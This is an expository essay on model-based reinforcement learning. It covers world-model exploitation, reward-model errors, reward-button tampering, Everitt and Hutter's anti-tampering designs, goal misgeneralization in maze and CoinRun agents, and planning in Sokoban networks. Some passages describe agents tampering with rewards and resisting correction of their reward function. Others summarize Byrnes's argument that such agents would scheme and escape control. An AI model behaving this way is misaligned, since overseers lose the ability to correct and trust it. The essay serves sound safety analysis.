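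In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) deliberately used reinforcement learning to find policies that exploited the model to earn artificially high returns. They then ran those policies on the real robot and retrained the model on the results. Training a humanoid to lift a box by its handle took seven rounds, which supplied 4.4 of the 20.9 hours of data. This method is effective but requires a robot that can safely run a policy known to be wrong.

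A model learns most from failures that it can compare with successes. Xu and colleagues' altered demonstrations begin with the same moves as successful runs. Training on these failures widened the difference between the values of successes and failures to 0.124, compared with 0.014 for the same number of ordinary policy failures.

### Other defences and what they give up

**Short rollouts** leave less time for errors to build up. If a model has a 1 percent chance of a serious error at each step, 86 percent of 15-step rollouts contain none, but fewer than 1 percent of 500-step rollouts do. MBPO and Dreamer both rely on short rollouts. The agent then depends on its critic to estimate rewards after the rollout ends, and a critic trained on imagined rewards can also have errors. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives a "safe horizon" for a relaxed version of its definition. Jiang and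 colleagues kept rollouts short by starting some of them just before the point where the policy tended to fail. Without these starting points, success fell from 82.5 to 79.7 percent. They had to set the point separately for each task.

**Ensembles** are groups of models trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The models tend to agree where data are plentiful, so disagreement suggests that data are sparse and the predictions may be unreliable. Training several models multiplies the computation required, which is a serious obstacle for models with billions of parameters. The models can also make the same mistake. If all the recordings show successful grasps, every model may predict success even for a grasp that would fail.

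**Pessimism** turns such a warning into a lower reward. MOPO, an offline method from 2020, trains the policy on

r̂(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

where u estimates the model's uncertainty and λ sets the size of the penalty. MOReL, from the same year, ends an imagined rollout with a large penalty when it enters a region the model doesn't know. Either method could stop the office robot from driving through an imaginary gap in a wall. They would also keep it out of a real gap that its recordings happen not to show.

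In *HaWMPO*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea to video models. They trained a network to give each predicted clip a hallucination score H between 0 and 1, then multiplied the reward by 1 − αH, where α sets the strength of the penalty. At α = 0.3, two imagined successes with scores of 0.1 and 0.6 would earn 0.97 and 0.82, so training favours the more believable one. Average success on three LIBERO suites rose from 48.7 percent before reinforcement learning to 63.7 percent after it. Their version of Jiang and colleagues' method, which left out that method's new data, reached 60.9 percent. The best α was 0.3 on two suites and 1 on the third, and too large a value discards useful experience. On a real robot, the method succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, compared with 27 for the original policy, but this is too few trials to be confident of an improvement.

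Lower predicted values aren't necessarily more accurate. On the LIBERO-10 suite, the model that Xu and colleagues tested rated only 2.5 percent of failures above 0.5, but it also rated about 99 percent of successes at or below 0.5.

Staying near observed behaviour keeps the policy where the model has data. Dreamer 4 does this by penalizing departures from its cloned policy, though it misses some discoveries as a result. *Towards VLA-Dreamer* (2026) also keeps the policy near observed behaviour, and uses short rollouts as well. Amigo and colleagues trained their policies from scratch without this restraint, which may partly explain why they needed so many rounds of repair.

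**A joint objective** addresses the mismatch itself. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach et al., 2022) proposed one in which updates to the model and the policy both raise a lower bound on the real expected return. A classifier learns to tell real transitions from imagined ones. The model learns to produce transitions that look real, and the policy loses reward for going where they don't. This is more complicated than training a model only to predict, and the training is adversarial, as in a generative adversarial network, so it can be unstable. The bound also depends on the classifier, which has to learn from real data.

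### The reward model as a weak point

Even if an agent predicts perfectly what happens next, it can learn the wrong thing from a bad reward model. Dreamer-type agents have particular trouble with rare rewards, because a reward model that always predicts zero is right on nearly every step, and training penalises it as much for predicting a reward one step early or late as for missing the reward altogether. DreamSmooth, a 2023 method by Vint Lee and colleagues, spreads each recorded reward over neighbouring steps before the reward model learns from it. This helped Dreamer-type agents learn long tasks with sparse rewards better, though they then train on rewards the environment never gave.

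HarmonyDream, by Haoyu Ma and colleagues, addresses a related imbalance. An image contains thousands of numbers and a reward only one, so the image dominates the world model's training. Rebalancing the two raised success on visual robot tasks by 10 to 69 percentage points. HarmonyDream keeps image reconstruction and only stops it from outweighing the reward, so this result is consistent with Hafner and colleagues' finding that Dreamer depends mostly on reconstructing images.

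Optimization can also find inputs that fool a reward model. *StressDream* (2026) steers a video model toward bad outcomes so that a policy can practise on them. A vision-language model scores the video, and sometimes the score rose without any meaningful change in what the video showed. The paper reports that reward models trained from scratch for one task were more vulnerable to this than those trained on internet-scale data.

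### Does the policy pursue predicted reward?

The Doom agent's controller chooses movements by multiplying z and h by fixed weights, without comparing possible futures. CMA-ES compared the scores of different controllers and kept the ones whose movements put fireballs out. Although the agent looks as if it worked out how to cheat, the pursuit of predicted reward happened during that selection. As with Dreamer's actor, editing only the predicted deaths would not change the controller's movements until it was trained further.

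Planners can exploit a model in the stronger sense, by computing a false prediction and choosing an action because of it. MuZero's unguided search did something similar in Hamrick and colleagues' tests when it headed for states with inflated values. The planner with the magic grasps is a mixed case, because training through the model had shaped how it planned.

Neither kind of exploitation shows that an agent prefers reward to the task. In the imagined Doom, the player survives when the fireball goes out, and survival is both the task and the reward. In the imagined grasp, the cube ends up in the robot's hand. A policy that aims at holding cubes and one that aims at reward would both learn this grasp, even though it misses the real cube. This isn't reward tampering either, since neither agent interferes with the process that assigns reward in the real world.

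Errors in the reward model are more informative. If the classifier wrongly scores frames that plainly show the cube on the table as successes, and the policy steers toward those frames as a result, the policy isn't aiming at holding the cube. It might be aiming at reward, or it might have learned to produce whatever visual pattern the classifier mis-scores. Correcting the classifier without retraining the policy would not distinguish these possibilities if the policy never uses the classifier's output.

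## A reward button: what imagination changes about reward tampering

Policies can exploit a reward model's mistakes, but an accurate reward model also causes trouble if the environment rewards something its designers didn't want. Suppose a robot trains the way Dreamer does and receives a reward of 1 for each object it tidies away, as counted by a program on a computer in the building. An engineer has left a test button on a far wall, and pressing it makes the computer send a reward of 10 instead of the program's result. The robot is hypothetical, and its behaviour here is deduced from Dreamer's training rules, not observed in an experiment.

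### One press

Before the first press, the agent has no data on the reward for pressing the button. The reward model still predicts a reward for an imagined press, but it has to extrapolate from other states. The prediction might be close to 0 if the button looks like the rest of the wall, or closer to 1 if it looks like an object in its proper place. Imagination can't correct this prediction, because the reward for every imagined press comes from the same reward model.

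Suppose the robot has recorded 100 episodes of 500 choices each when it brushes against the button and receives a reward of 10. At the first Dreamer's settings, the 100 updates before the next episode replay 250,000 steps from a store of 50,000, so the press is replayed about five times. Over the next 100 episodes it is replayed roughly 350 times, even if the robot never presses the button again. Reward models can miss rare rewards, but this one's size makes it hard to miss. If training penalizes squared error, predicting 0 for the press adds a hundred times as much loss as predicting 0 for a tidied object.

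One example doesn't show which part of the event produced the reward. The model might predict a reward of 10 for touching the button or for standing in that corner. If it predicts 10 for the corner, the policy learns to stand there until real visits show that standing there gives no reward.

Some imagined rollouts start from the recorded states just before the press, and a few of these reach the button. The critic then raises its estimates for the states they started from, and rollouts that end in those states raise the estimates for states farther away. With 15-step rollouts, it takes at least four such stages for the value to reach a state 50 moves from the button. With a discount factor of 0.99, a press after 50 moves is then worth 0.99⁵⁰ × 10, or about 6.05, compared with about 0.95 for tidying an object after five moves.

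These two numbers compare one press with one object. If the robot can tidy an object every five steps, then 50 steps of tidying are worth about 7.66, and a button that gives reward only once isn't worth the trip until the room is nearly clean. If the button gives reward on every step, going to it and pressing it forever is worth about 605, compared with 19 for tidying forever.

### The same press without a world model

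A robot trained with REINFORCE in the real building also learns from the press. The return from each earlier action in that episode includes the discounted 10, so the update makes all of those actions more likely, even those that had nothing to do with the button. But REINFORCE uses the episode for only one update and then discards it. If the robot used to press the button by accident once in 1,000 episodes and the update doubles that rate, it will take about 500 more episodes on average to press it again.

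A Q-learning robot with a replay buffer has no world model either, but it keeps the record. With enough replay, the button's value spreads back to earlier states, as the goal's value did in the Dyna-Q example with four squares, so a state 50 moves from the button also gets a value of 6.05.

Dreamer can go somewhat further, since it can imagine routes to the button that no recording contains, but this is a difference of degree. The outcome in this example depends mostly on whether the agent keeps reusing the recorded press, and many model-free agents do. The note limiting Turner's essay to model-free policy gradients therefore sets a slightly odd boundary for this example. It excludes the Q-learner, which is model-free but doesn't learn by policy gradient.

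### Would a capable robot stay away?

Turner argued that a capable agent might avoid a reward button because pressing it would change the agent's goals. A commenter on *Reward button alignment*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, quotes Turner on what happens if the agent presses the button early, while exploring. Turner accepts that credit assignment would then make another press more likely. He suggests keeping the button out of reach until the AI can model what a press would do to it, and expects that a sufficiently reflective AI probably won't seek the button after that.

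Dreamer's training gives the robot no reason to develop this kind of caution. In an imagined rollout, pressing the button yields a predicted reward of 10, and the same policy keeps acting until the rollout ends. The world model predicts camera images and rewards, not changes to the policy's parameters, so the rollout doesn't show that training on the press would turn a robot that tidies into one that presses the button. A robot would have to acquire the caution somewhere else, for instance from a language model trained on text about reward buttons.

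Suppose the robot has somehow acquired a tendency to avoid the button. Before the first press, this tendency can sustain itself, because the policy determines which real experience the robot collects. If the robot stays away, the reward model gets no evidence that pressing the button gives reward. But after a single accidental press, staying away doesn't remove the record of it. The policy doesn't control which records training replays, where imagined rollouts start or what reward the model predicts for them.

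But the policy chooses the actions in those rollouts. If it never pressed the button, even when a rollout started right beside it, REINFORCE would have no successful press to reinforce. It is hard for the policy to keep its chance of pressing at zero in DreamerV2 and DreamerV3, because their training objective also rewards varied actions. If the policy pressed 1 percent of the time from the recorded state before the press, and training replayed that state five times between episodes, an imagined press from there would occur about once in 20 episodes. The first Dreamer's pathwise gradient might not need an imagined press at all if predicted reward slopes upward near the button. Avoiding the button would therefore slow the training but probably wouldn't stop it.

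If the robot watches the engineer test the button and receives 10 each time, the reward model can learn to predict reward from a press, even if the robot has never pressed the button itself. In Turner's example of the AI that puts trash in a can, a person presses the button each time the AI is rewarded. The reward model might learn to predict reward from the trash in the can, from the press or from both. If it relies on the press, and the world model can predict that the robot's gripper would push the button down as a finger does, the robot can learn in imagination to press the button before it has ever tried. Keeping the button out of reach during early training would not prevent this.

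### Byrnes on desires and reward

Turner's warning that reward need not become an agent's goal was about learners without a model. Byrnes makes a similar claim about agents that plan with one. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, he describes an agent that learns a world model, a reward model and a value function, and plans with them to choose actions. The agent can't evaluate the true reward function on hypothetical situations, so it has to learn to predict rewards from the ones it observes.

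Byrnes divides this system into an agent with desires (the reward model and value function) and a "demon" that edits them (the learning rule). When a situation turns out better or worse than the agent expected, the demon changes how desirable the agent finds it. The demon doesn't understand the world, so it uses rules of thumb, such as crediting whatever the agent was thinking about when the reward came. Byrnes says the system as a whole is a reward maximizer, but the part that makes plans is trying to satisfy its current desires, which are generally about things in the world.

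The agent might still come to desire the reward signal, which Byrnes calls wireheading. He distinguishes a weak drive, in which the agent wants more reward, all else being equal, from a strong one, in which it wants nothing else. He thinks almost all people have at most the weak drive, and expects the same of AI systems built this way, because credit also goes to many other things that come before reward.

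One of his reasons is that a reward model tends to keep relying on the first good predictor of reward it learns. Suppose the model adds one weight when an object is put away and another when a light flashes, which happens whenever the reward computer sends 1. If the robot learned to tidy before it could see the light, the weight for the object is already 1 when the light comes into view. The prediction is correct, so there is no error to learn from and the light's weight stays at 0. If the robot had seen both from the beginning, each weight would have risen to 0.5, and the robot would expect a reward of 0.5 for making the light flash without tidying.

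This protects the robot only from new ways of predicting rewards it already expects. The test button gives a reward of 10 where the robot expected about 0, so the demon has a large error to correct. Byrnes wrote that a robot controlled by a reward remote might or might not want to grab it, and he advised against building one.

Wanting the button is also different from wanting the signal. Suppose the robot has learned to press the button, and the engineer then cuts the wire. If the replay buffer holds ten rewarded presses and ten unrewarded ones, and the robot can't see that the wire is cut, the reward prediction with the smallest squared error is 5. From 50 moves away, a press is then worth about 3, still more than one nearby object. The robot keeps going to the button because presses used to produce reward, even though they no longer do. It may also ignore an easier way to get reward, such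 as changing a number on the reward computer, if it has never tried anything similar. By Turner's definition, a robot like this doesn't *reliably* choose reward over the task.

Byrnes argues that even with a lot of learning, the value function might not come to match true reward, so the distinction between the two could remain. He expects powerful AI to work in a changing world, with far too many possible actions to try them all, and some that can't be undone. He also argues that a planner has to rely on learned values when it considers a half-formed idea, such as a new kind of microscope, because no programmer could write a reward function that scores such an idea. Both points seem right, but neither makes the button safe, because a value function that never converges can still be accurate about the button.

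Byrnes's 2025 essay *Reward button alignment* considers what would happen if programmers deliberately connected an AI's reward to a physical button. In general, he expects this to produce an AI that wants a person to press the button, much as a few doses of an addictive drug make an animal want more. The person can then offer to press it in exchange for work. The set-up helps explain why Byrnes is more definite here than in his earlier remark about the remote. If the person presses the button for many different jobs, the press is the only thing that comes before every reward, so it is likely to get most of the credit.

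An AI that wants its button pressed has a reason to take over the button. In *Self dialogue*, Byrnes has a pessimist argue that the AI would do this if it got the chance, while an optimist replies that language models trained on human feedback don't seem to behave that way. The pessimist doubts the optimist's evidence but admits that he is more worried about model-based agents. In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming*, Byrnes argues more broadly that rewards based only on outward behaviour and the state of the world will lead advanced AI to act cooperatively while it looks for a chance to escape control. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he makes the same objection to David Silver and Richard Sutton's plan for agents that learn from experience, and compares the resulting AI to human sociopaths who cooperate only when it benefits them.

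These predictions are about a variation on actor-critic, model-based reinforcement learning that Byrnes says nobody has invented yet. He believes the human brain works this way too, and his revised series, *New version of intro to brain like AGI safety*, traces even compassion to innate rewards. Dreamer has an actor, a critic and a world model, but its actor doesn't compare plans, and the tidying robot has no model of people it could use to deceive them. Byrnes's description of MuZero-like planners fits the robot only in part. The robot's critic would come to value button presses as he describes, but the robot doesn't consult these "desires" when it acts.

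### Two ways to score an imagined press

Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, look for agent designs that would leave such a button alone however capable the agent became. They change what the agent optimizes rather than better protecting the reward computer, because they expect a sufficiently capable agent to get around most defences.

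Their main example is a grid with one diamond, three rocks and a goal area. The agent's reward at each step is

R = Θ_d × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_r × (rocks in the goal area)

Θ_d starts at 1 and Θ_r at −1, because the user wants diamonds and no rocks. But each number has its own square on the grid, and its sign flips when the agent steps there. If the agent avoids both squares, it can earn at most 1 per step, by bringing in the diamond. If it flips Θ_r and brings in the diamond and all three rocks, it earns 4 per step, although by the user's original standard that is worth 1 − 3 = −2.

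A standard agent scores each imagined state by the reward it would receive there, using whatever values Θ would have by then. It will therefore plan to flip Θ_r. Everitt and Hutter's alternative, current-reward-function optimization, scores every future state by the values of Θ that hold *now*:

Standard: E[ Σ R(Sₖ; Θₖ) ]

Current reward function: E[ Σ R(Sₖ; Θₜ) ]

Here t is the present step and k runs over future ones. Flipping Θ_r changes only later values of Θ, which don't appear in the second sum. Each rock the agent brought in would still score −1, so it gains nothing from the flip. Everitt and Hutter trace this idea to Schmidhuber's 2007 work on programs that can rewrite their own code. The agent needs to be able to evaluate the reward function on states it hasn't visited, which Everitt and Hutter call query access.

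In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter tested this with trained agents in a similar grid, where the agent can change the rules by pushing words around. The standard agent soon learned to push the reward word and then collect rocks, which were more plentiful than diamonds. The agent that used the current reward function didn't tamper. The standard agent earned more reward but did much worse at collecting diamonds.

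The agent that didn't tamper in this test was model-free. It learned one value function for rocks and another for diamonds, and maximized whichever one the current reward description specified. If it pushed the word by accident, it could switch to maximizing rocks. The experiment shows that the scoring rule can prevent tampering in a small grid where the designers can read the reward description directly. It doesn't test an agent that, like Dreamer, learns to predict reward.

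Everitt and Hutter discuss such agents separately and point out that predicting the future reward signal can look deceptively similar to applying the current reward function. The two usually agree until the agent first encounters a tampered reward. After that, a good reward model learns to predict high reward for tampering, and the agent starts to prefer it, so an accurate model makes the problem worse. They name Ha and Schmidhuber's agent and SimPLe among the systems that learn rewards this way.

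Dreamer's reward model predicts the reward signal. For a state where the robot has pressed the button and tidied nothing, the tidying program would return 0, but Dreamer's reward model would return about 10 because it was trained on the 10 that the computer sent.

Dreamer also scores each imagined rollout with its current reward model, which it holds fixed while it trains the actor. A robot that could alter its own reward model would therefore gain no imagined reward from planning to do so. In that narrow sense, Dreamer does apply a current reward function. But this function predicts the reward signal, so it favours anything that produced the signal in the recorded data, including pressing the button.

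### Protecting the reward function

Everitt and Hutter's analysis also clarifies when an agent would avoid a button for Turner's reason. An agent that optimizes its current reward function can take into account that a different function would guide its later actions. In the grid, it would foresee that flipping Θ_r would lead it to bring in rocks, which it dislikes now, so it would keep off that square. The same caution gives the agent a reason to stop its user from correcting the reward function.

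Alternatively, the agent can plan as if it would keep optimizing the current reward function even if that function changed. This agent has no reason to tamper with the function or to avoid changing it by accident. It would walk over the squares if they were on the shortest route, then do what the changed function rewarded. It wouldn't resist correction, but it might start something that nobody could stop later, such as a diamond factory.

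Dreamer's rollouts resemble this second kind of planning, because the policy never changes within them. The robot therefore combines the less cautious planning with a reward model that learns to predict high reward from the button. Neither of Everitt and Hutter's designs has both weaknesses.

Everitt, Kumar and Hutter believe that most model-based algorithms would be fairly easy to convert to their method. An engineer could replace the robot's learned reward model with the tidying program, applied to imagined states. The program would need an input it can read, so it might count objects in images that the decoder generates from the latent state. For DreamerV3, the engineer would also have to change the recorded 10 to 0.

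This works only if someone can write the program. In the discussion of *Reward function design*, a commenter asks why anyone who could write down the right motivation perfectly would still use reinforcement learning instead of giving that motivation directly to a planner. A program that counts tidied objects is simple enough to try writing. But for most things people want from a robot, developers are uncertain what the reward function should be, so they learn it from human judgements.

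If an agent learns its reward function from people, it can tamper with their feedback instead. Everitt and Hutter add an expert and a fool to the grid. The expert tells the agent truthfully whether the user wants rocks and diamonds, while the fool approves of both. An agent that maximizes the reward it expects to receive will usually visit the fool and collect everything. An agent that scores plans by its current estimate of what the user wants, ignoring how later feedback might change that estimate, has no reason to prefer the fool, but it may still meet him by accident and believe him.

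Scoring states correctly also doesn't help if the agent can falsify the program's input. A robot could hold a photograph of a tidy room in front of its camera, and a program that counts objects in the image would give the robot the maximum score. Everitt and Hutter treat this as a separate form of tampering because the reward function stays the same and only its input is false.

Dreamer 4 comes closer to their design than earlier versions do, because its reward head is frozen and could not change if the agent later pressed a button. But this protection depends on the recordings. If they showed players pressing such a button, and the labels counted each press as a success, the reward head would predict reward for pressing it from the start of imagination training, and no later experience would correct that prediction.

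## A cheese maze and Sokoban: testing what a trained policy pursues and computes

The tidying robot was hypothetical, but researchers have trained real agents in mazes and puzzles and examined what they had learned to pursue. Some researchers moved the reward away from where it had always been during training. Others looked for planning inside networks that had no world model. None of these agents was a Dreamer, so applying the results to Dreamer requires working out how its training differs from theirs.

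### Moving the cheese

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) studies goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong thing there. In one experiment, the agent was a mouse that had to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers put the cheese in random places, the mouse ignored it and found its way to the corner.

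The researchers trained the mouse with PPO, one of the methods Turner's note names. They also trained other mice with the cheese placed anywhere in a larger square region at the corner. The larger the region, the more often the mice found cheese elsewhere, but they still used location as a guide until the region was quite large.

In another maze, the mouse learned to reach a yellow line placed at random, so location was no longer a clue. It then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and went to the gem 89 percent of the time. The training reward was equally consistent with pursuing yellow objects and pursuing lines, so something about the network or the training method must have favoured colour.

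In all of these tests the reward function was the same as in training, so a mouse that reliably went to the reward would have gone to the cheese. But the tests don't quite show that the mouse had no interest in reward. The reward had always been in the corner before, and the network's input doesn't indicate where the reward is now. A mouse that pursued reward and expected to find it in the corner would have made the same mistake.

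### Inside the maze network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), a project that Turner supervised, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied one of these mice closely. During training, the cheese lay somewhere in the five-by-five corner region, so the mouse had to find it and couldn't just run to the corner.

The mouse ran 10,000 random mazes. In 5,239 of them, the cheese lay outside the training region and the route to it split from the route to the corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of those 5,239 mazes. In others it went toward the corner, and sometimes it reached neither. A model using three distances, including the one from the split to the cheese, predicted with 82.4 percent accuracy whether the mouse would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing that it would.

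One of the three, the straight-line distance to the cheese, is hard to reconcile with planning toward reward. It affected the mouse's choice even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps along the path. With a discount factor of 0.99, a cheese reward of 10 that is thirty steps away has a discounted value of about 7.4, whether the cheese is at the far end of the maze or just behind a wall. A planner that maximized discounted reward would therefore ignore straight-line distance. The two distances are correlated, so the statistics can't separate their effects perfectly, but the effect of straight-line distance also appeared in most of the other networks the researchers tested.

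The result also complicates the argument that training selects for reward. In the five-by-five version, running to the corner and stopping there would often have earned nothing, yet the trained mouse still tended to go to the corner. Training had kept that tendency as part of a mixture that together found the cheese in nearly every training maze.

Mini and colleagues then looked for where the network represents the cheese's location. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers, and eleven of them track where the cheese is. The researchers replaced the values in those eleven channels with values from another maze and checked whether the mouse's most likely action changed where the routes split. It changed in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place.

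They could also redirect the mouse by setting just one of 32,768 numbers to a large positive value. The mouse then often headed for the corresponding part of the maze. This worked less well for places far from the usual route to the corner, and moving the real cheese had a stronger effect, so the eleven channels are only part of the mechanism. The edited number marks a place in the maze, not an amount of reward, as expected if the network has learned to go to cheese. The network could still represent reward elsewhere.

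### Would Dreamer find the cheese?

In a 2023 online discussion of the maze results, one critic argued that the network was too weak to reveal much about smarter agents, and predicted that a policy trained with Dreamer would look more like a reward maximizer. In an early count, the PPO mouse reached the cheese in 69 percent of mazes. The critic offered even odds that a DreamerV3 agent would exceed 90 percent, and gave a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 99 percent.

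Turner expected Dreamer to learn faster but still to miss the cheese sometimes. He said he would be somewhat surprised if it reached the cheese more than 90 percent of the time, and very surprised if it did so more than 99 percent of the time. He admitted that he didn't know the algorithm, and said his expectations would be substantially different if it planned with its world model when choosing actions. The critic correctly replied that Dreamer doesn't do this.

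Nobody seems to have published results from this experiment or from any other test for goal misgeneralization in a Dreamer-type agent, so readers can judge the forecasts only by the reasons given for them.

The critic's main reason was that Dreamer's developers had worked harder to produce maximizers than Langosco's team, who only needed policies good enough to study. But the developers measured success by reward on tasks like those in training. The mouse trained with PPO already found the cheese in nearly every training maze, so a stronger learner would have had little missed reward to learn from.

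A world model doesn't supply the missing information either, because it learns from the same mazes. If the cheese is always on the corner square, every rewarded picture shows the mouse both on the cheese and in the corner. The reward model can predict reward perfectly from either fact, so it may learn to use the corner. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that an agent which plans with a biased reward model may misgeneralize more as its predictions of the world improve, because it plans more competently toward the wrong goal.

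In the five-by-five version, the records would include many moments when the mouse stood in the corner region without touching the cheese and got no reward. A good reward model would have to learn that reward depends on touching the cheese, and it might then also predict reward correctly when the cheese is in the middle of the maze. Even with a correct reward model, Dreamer's actor could still learn to run to the corner, because it practises in imagined rollouts that start from recorded states, and in all of those the cheese is in the corner region. Unless the world model happens to move the cheese, the actor never gets predicted reward for turning off toward cheese elsewhere.

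A planner with the same world model would use the reward model in the new maze and might go straight to the cheese. To do so, its search would have to reach far enough, and its world model would have to be able to represent cheese in an unfamiliar place.

In the critic's favor, Dreamer trains its latent state to reconstruct the image, so its actor may receive a more accurate location for the cheese than PPO's network extracts from reward alone. But the mouse sees a 25-by-25 grid shown in 64 by 64 pixels, which leaves only six or seven pixels for the cheese. Dreamer might hardly encode it, as may have happened with the one-pixel ball in Video Pinball. I think Turner's forecast is better supported, but the experiment would be inexpensive and could easily prove it wrong.

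An actor's behavior can also differ from what its own critic values. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in the game CoinRun with the coin always beside a wall at the right-hand end of the level. The critic learned to give high values to the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to those values. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic gave the highest value to standing next to it, but the actor walked through it all 114 times it got there. The actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value reaching the wall. Dreamer's actor also learns from a critic, so the same mismatch could occur there.

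More varied training probably matters more than the choice of algorithm. When 2 percent of the CoinRun training levels had a coin in a random place, the agents generalized much better. Turner thought that training with the cheese on 25 squares scattered through the maze would have a good chance of producing a mouse that came closer to seeking cheese everywhere.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) rebuilds the corner maze to test a way of choosing such levels. Regret is the best return possible in a level minus the return the agent gets. If the cheese is near the start and the mouse runs to the corner, it gets nothing and its regret is large. A training method that concentrates on high-regret levels will therefore keep using the mazes that expose the mistake, provided it can generate them. The study's level editor can generate them by moving the cheese at random,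 but Dreamer's imagination probably can't, because its world model was trained only on mazes with cheese in the corner.

### Planning without a world model

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. Because one careless move can make a level impossible, Sokoban is well suited to studying whether an agent plans.

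Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a recurrent network on Sokoban without a world model or a search procedure. The network, called DRC, stacks three recurrent layers, runs the stack three times for each move, and carries its memory over to the next move. They trained it with an actor-critic method that uses the score-function gradient, so it is close to the setting Turner's note describes. The reward was 10 for solving a level, 1 for pushing a box onto a target and −1 for pushing one off, with a small penalty for every step.

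After a billion steps, DRC solved 99 percent of new levels. An agent with forward simulation built into its design solved 84 percent. This doesn't by itself show that DRC plans, because an ordinary deep network without memory solved 96 percent. DRC also performed well on levels with more boxes than those used in training. Its success rate fell by 3.5 percent when the number of boxes rose from four to seven, while a smaller version with one layer lost 18.5 percent.

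Guez and colleagues got better evidence by forcing the trained agent to do nothing for up to ten steps at the start of each level. Neither the picture nor the network's parameters change during those steps, so any improvement has to come from further computation in the network's memory. The agent's performance on medium-difficulty levels improved by about 5 percent, while a simpler recurrent network didn't improve.

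Guez and colleagues generated random levels and kept those that a small DRC network, with its memory wiped before every move, failed ten times in a row. This makes the result more telling, because the extra time helped on puzzles that a policy starting afresh at each move had repeatedly failed to solve.

The effect has held up in later work. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports a gain of 4.7 percent from six thinking steps, with a slight decline beyond sixteen. The gain is larger on levels with longer solutions. On levels where short-sighted play does badly, the agent without thinking steps pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early, and six thinking steps prevented the mistake. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* also found that its DRC agent solved more medium and hard levels when it had to stand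 still for up to five steps.

These studies also looked inside the network with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from its memory. In the 2024 study, the probes extracted a plan that could be compared with the agent's later moves. The plan was inaccurate at first but improved rapidly with more thinking time. A probe can find information that a network never uses, so the researchers in both studies also altered the plan in the network's memory. The agent's later moves changed with it. Together with the gain from thinking time, this is strong evidence that DRC plans when it acts.

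DRC's plans concern where the boxes and the player will go. Planning of this kind doesn't require an estimate of reward, and nobody has shown that DRC's plans include one. An agent can plan to get boxes onto targets, just as the maze mouse goes to cheese, without representing the reward its designers give for it.

Still, the result weakens any argument that relies on the training method alone, because what an agent computes also depends on its architecture and task. Turner limited his essay to model-free policy gradients, yet the Sokoban network was trained by that kind of method and appears to plan. The maze mouse, by contrast, has no memory, and Turner considers search very awkward for a deep convolutional network to represent.

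Guez and colleagues also discuss amortization, asking whether a definition of planning would have to exclude a network trained to imitate a planner almost perfectly. They prefer to judge by behaviour. Their thinking-time test nevertheless partly separates such a network from one that plans, because a policy that has stored a planner's answers does no better with extra time before it acts.

Explicit search still solved more levels when given much more time. A larger DRC network solved 80 percent of the hardest levels in less than 48 minutes, while a tree search guided by a small DRC network solved 94 percent in ten hours.

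### Could Dreamer's policy plan like this?

Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of a Dreamer actor. Hafner and colleagues probed PlaNet's world model, since PlaNet has no actor.

Dreamer's design makes DRC-style planning less likely but doesn't rule it out. In DRC, the policy gradient trains the memory, so if holding a plan in memory helps the agent solve levels, training can make the agent do it more. Dreamer's only memory is in its world model, which the actor's training doesn't change.

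A plan for future moves doesn't help the world model predict either, since the model receives each action as an input. DreamerV3 is a partial exception, because value predictions also help shape its state. Judging whether a Sokoban level is still solvable would improve a value estimate, and requires some looking ahead. An actor with many layers might also search a few moves ahead within a single pass. Guez and colleagues accept that deep networks without memory could do this in principle, although theirs did worse than DRC.

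A simple way to test whether Dreamer uses extra thinking time is to train it on Sokoban and make it stand still at the start of each level. The image stays the same, so the latent state should soon settle and the actor should keep giving the same output. If the success rate doesn't change on levels where DRC improves with the extra time, Dreamer's actor is probably a stored policy in the ordinary sense. A rise would mean that computation in the world model's memory was helping to solve the puzzle.

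### A frozen policy that follows reward

DRC shows that a trained network can plan. Gwern uses a smaller example to show that it can also respond to reward after training has stopped. An agent chooses repeatedly between two levers, left and right, and one of them pays. (Researchers call this a two-armed bandit.)

A network with no input and no memory, trained with REINFORCE while the left lever gives reward, learns to choose left. If someone stops the training and swaps the levers, the network keeps choosing left forever. Even if training resumes, it needs many updates to reverse what it learned before it chooses the right lever, and the same happens after every later swap.

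A recurrent network can be trained in the same way, with the levers swapping from time to time and its past rewards given as input. Gwern says that if its parameters are then frozen, after a swap it chooses the wrong lever a few times, perhaps five, then abruptly changes to the other one and stays there.

A short calculation shows where such a number could come from. Suppose the good lever gives a reward 80 percent of the time and the bad one 20 percent, and the odds that someone has just swapped them are 1 to 1,000. A failure is four times as likely if they have been swapped, so each failure multiplies the odds by four. After four failures in a row the odds are 256 to 1,000, and after five they are 1,024 to 1,000, so the agent should try the other lever. If the good lever always gave a reward, one failure would be enough.

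Gwern concludes that REINFORCE, which contains no model itself, produced an inner algorithm in this example that models its environment and optimizes reward. He also argues that the reverse is possible, and that a simple rule could replace the recurrent network: stay with the same lever if it has given reward often enough recently, and otherwise switch. Such a rule follows reward without searching, predicting or representing anything beyond a running total. The example shows that a frozen policy can track reward, but not whether it would choose reward over the task, because the task is simply to pull the lever that gives reward.

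The recurrent network can adapt only because it receives its rewards as input and because the levers swapped during training. The first Dreamer computes its latent state from images and actions, not rewards, and the later versions don't feed the reward to the policy either.

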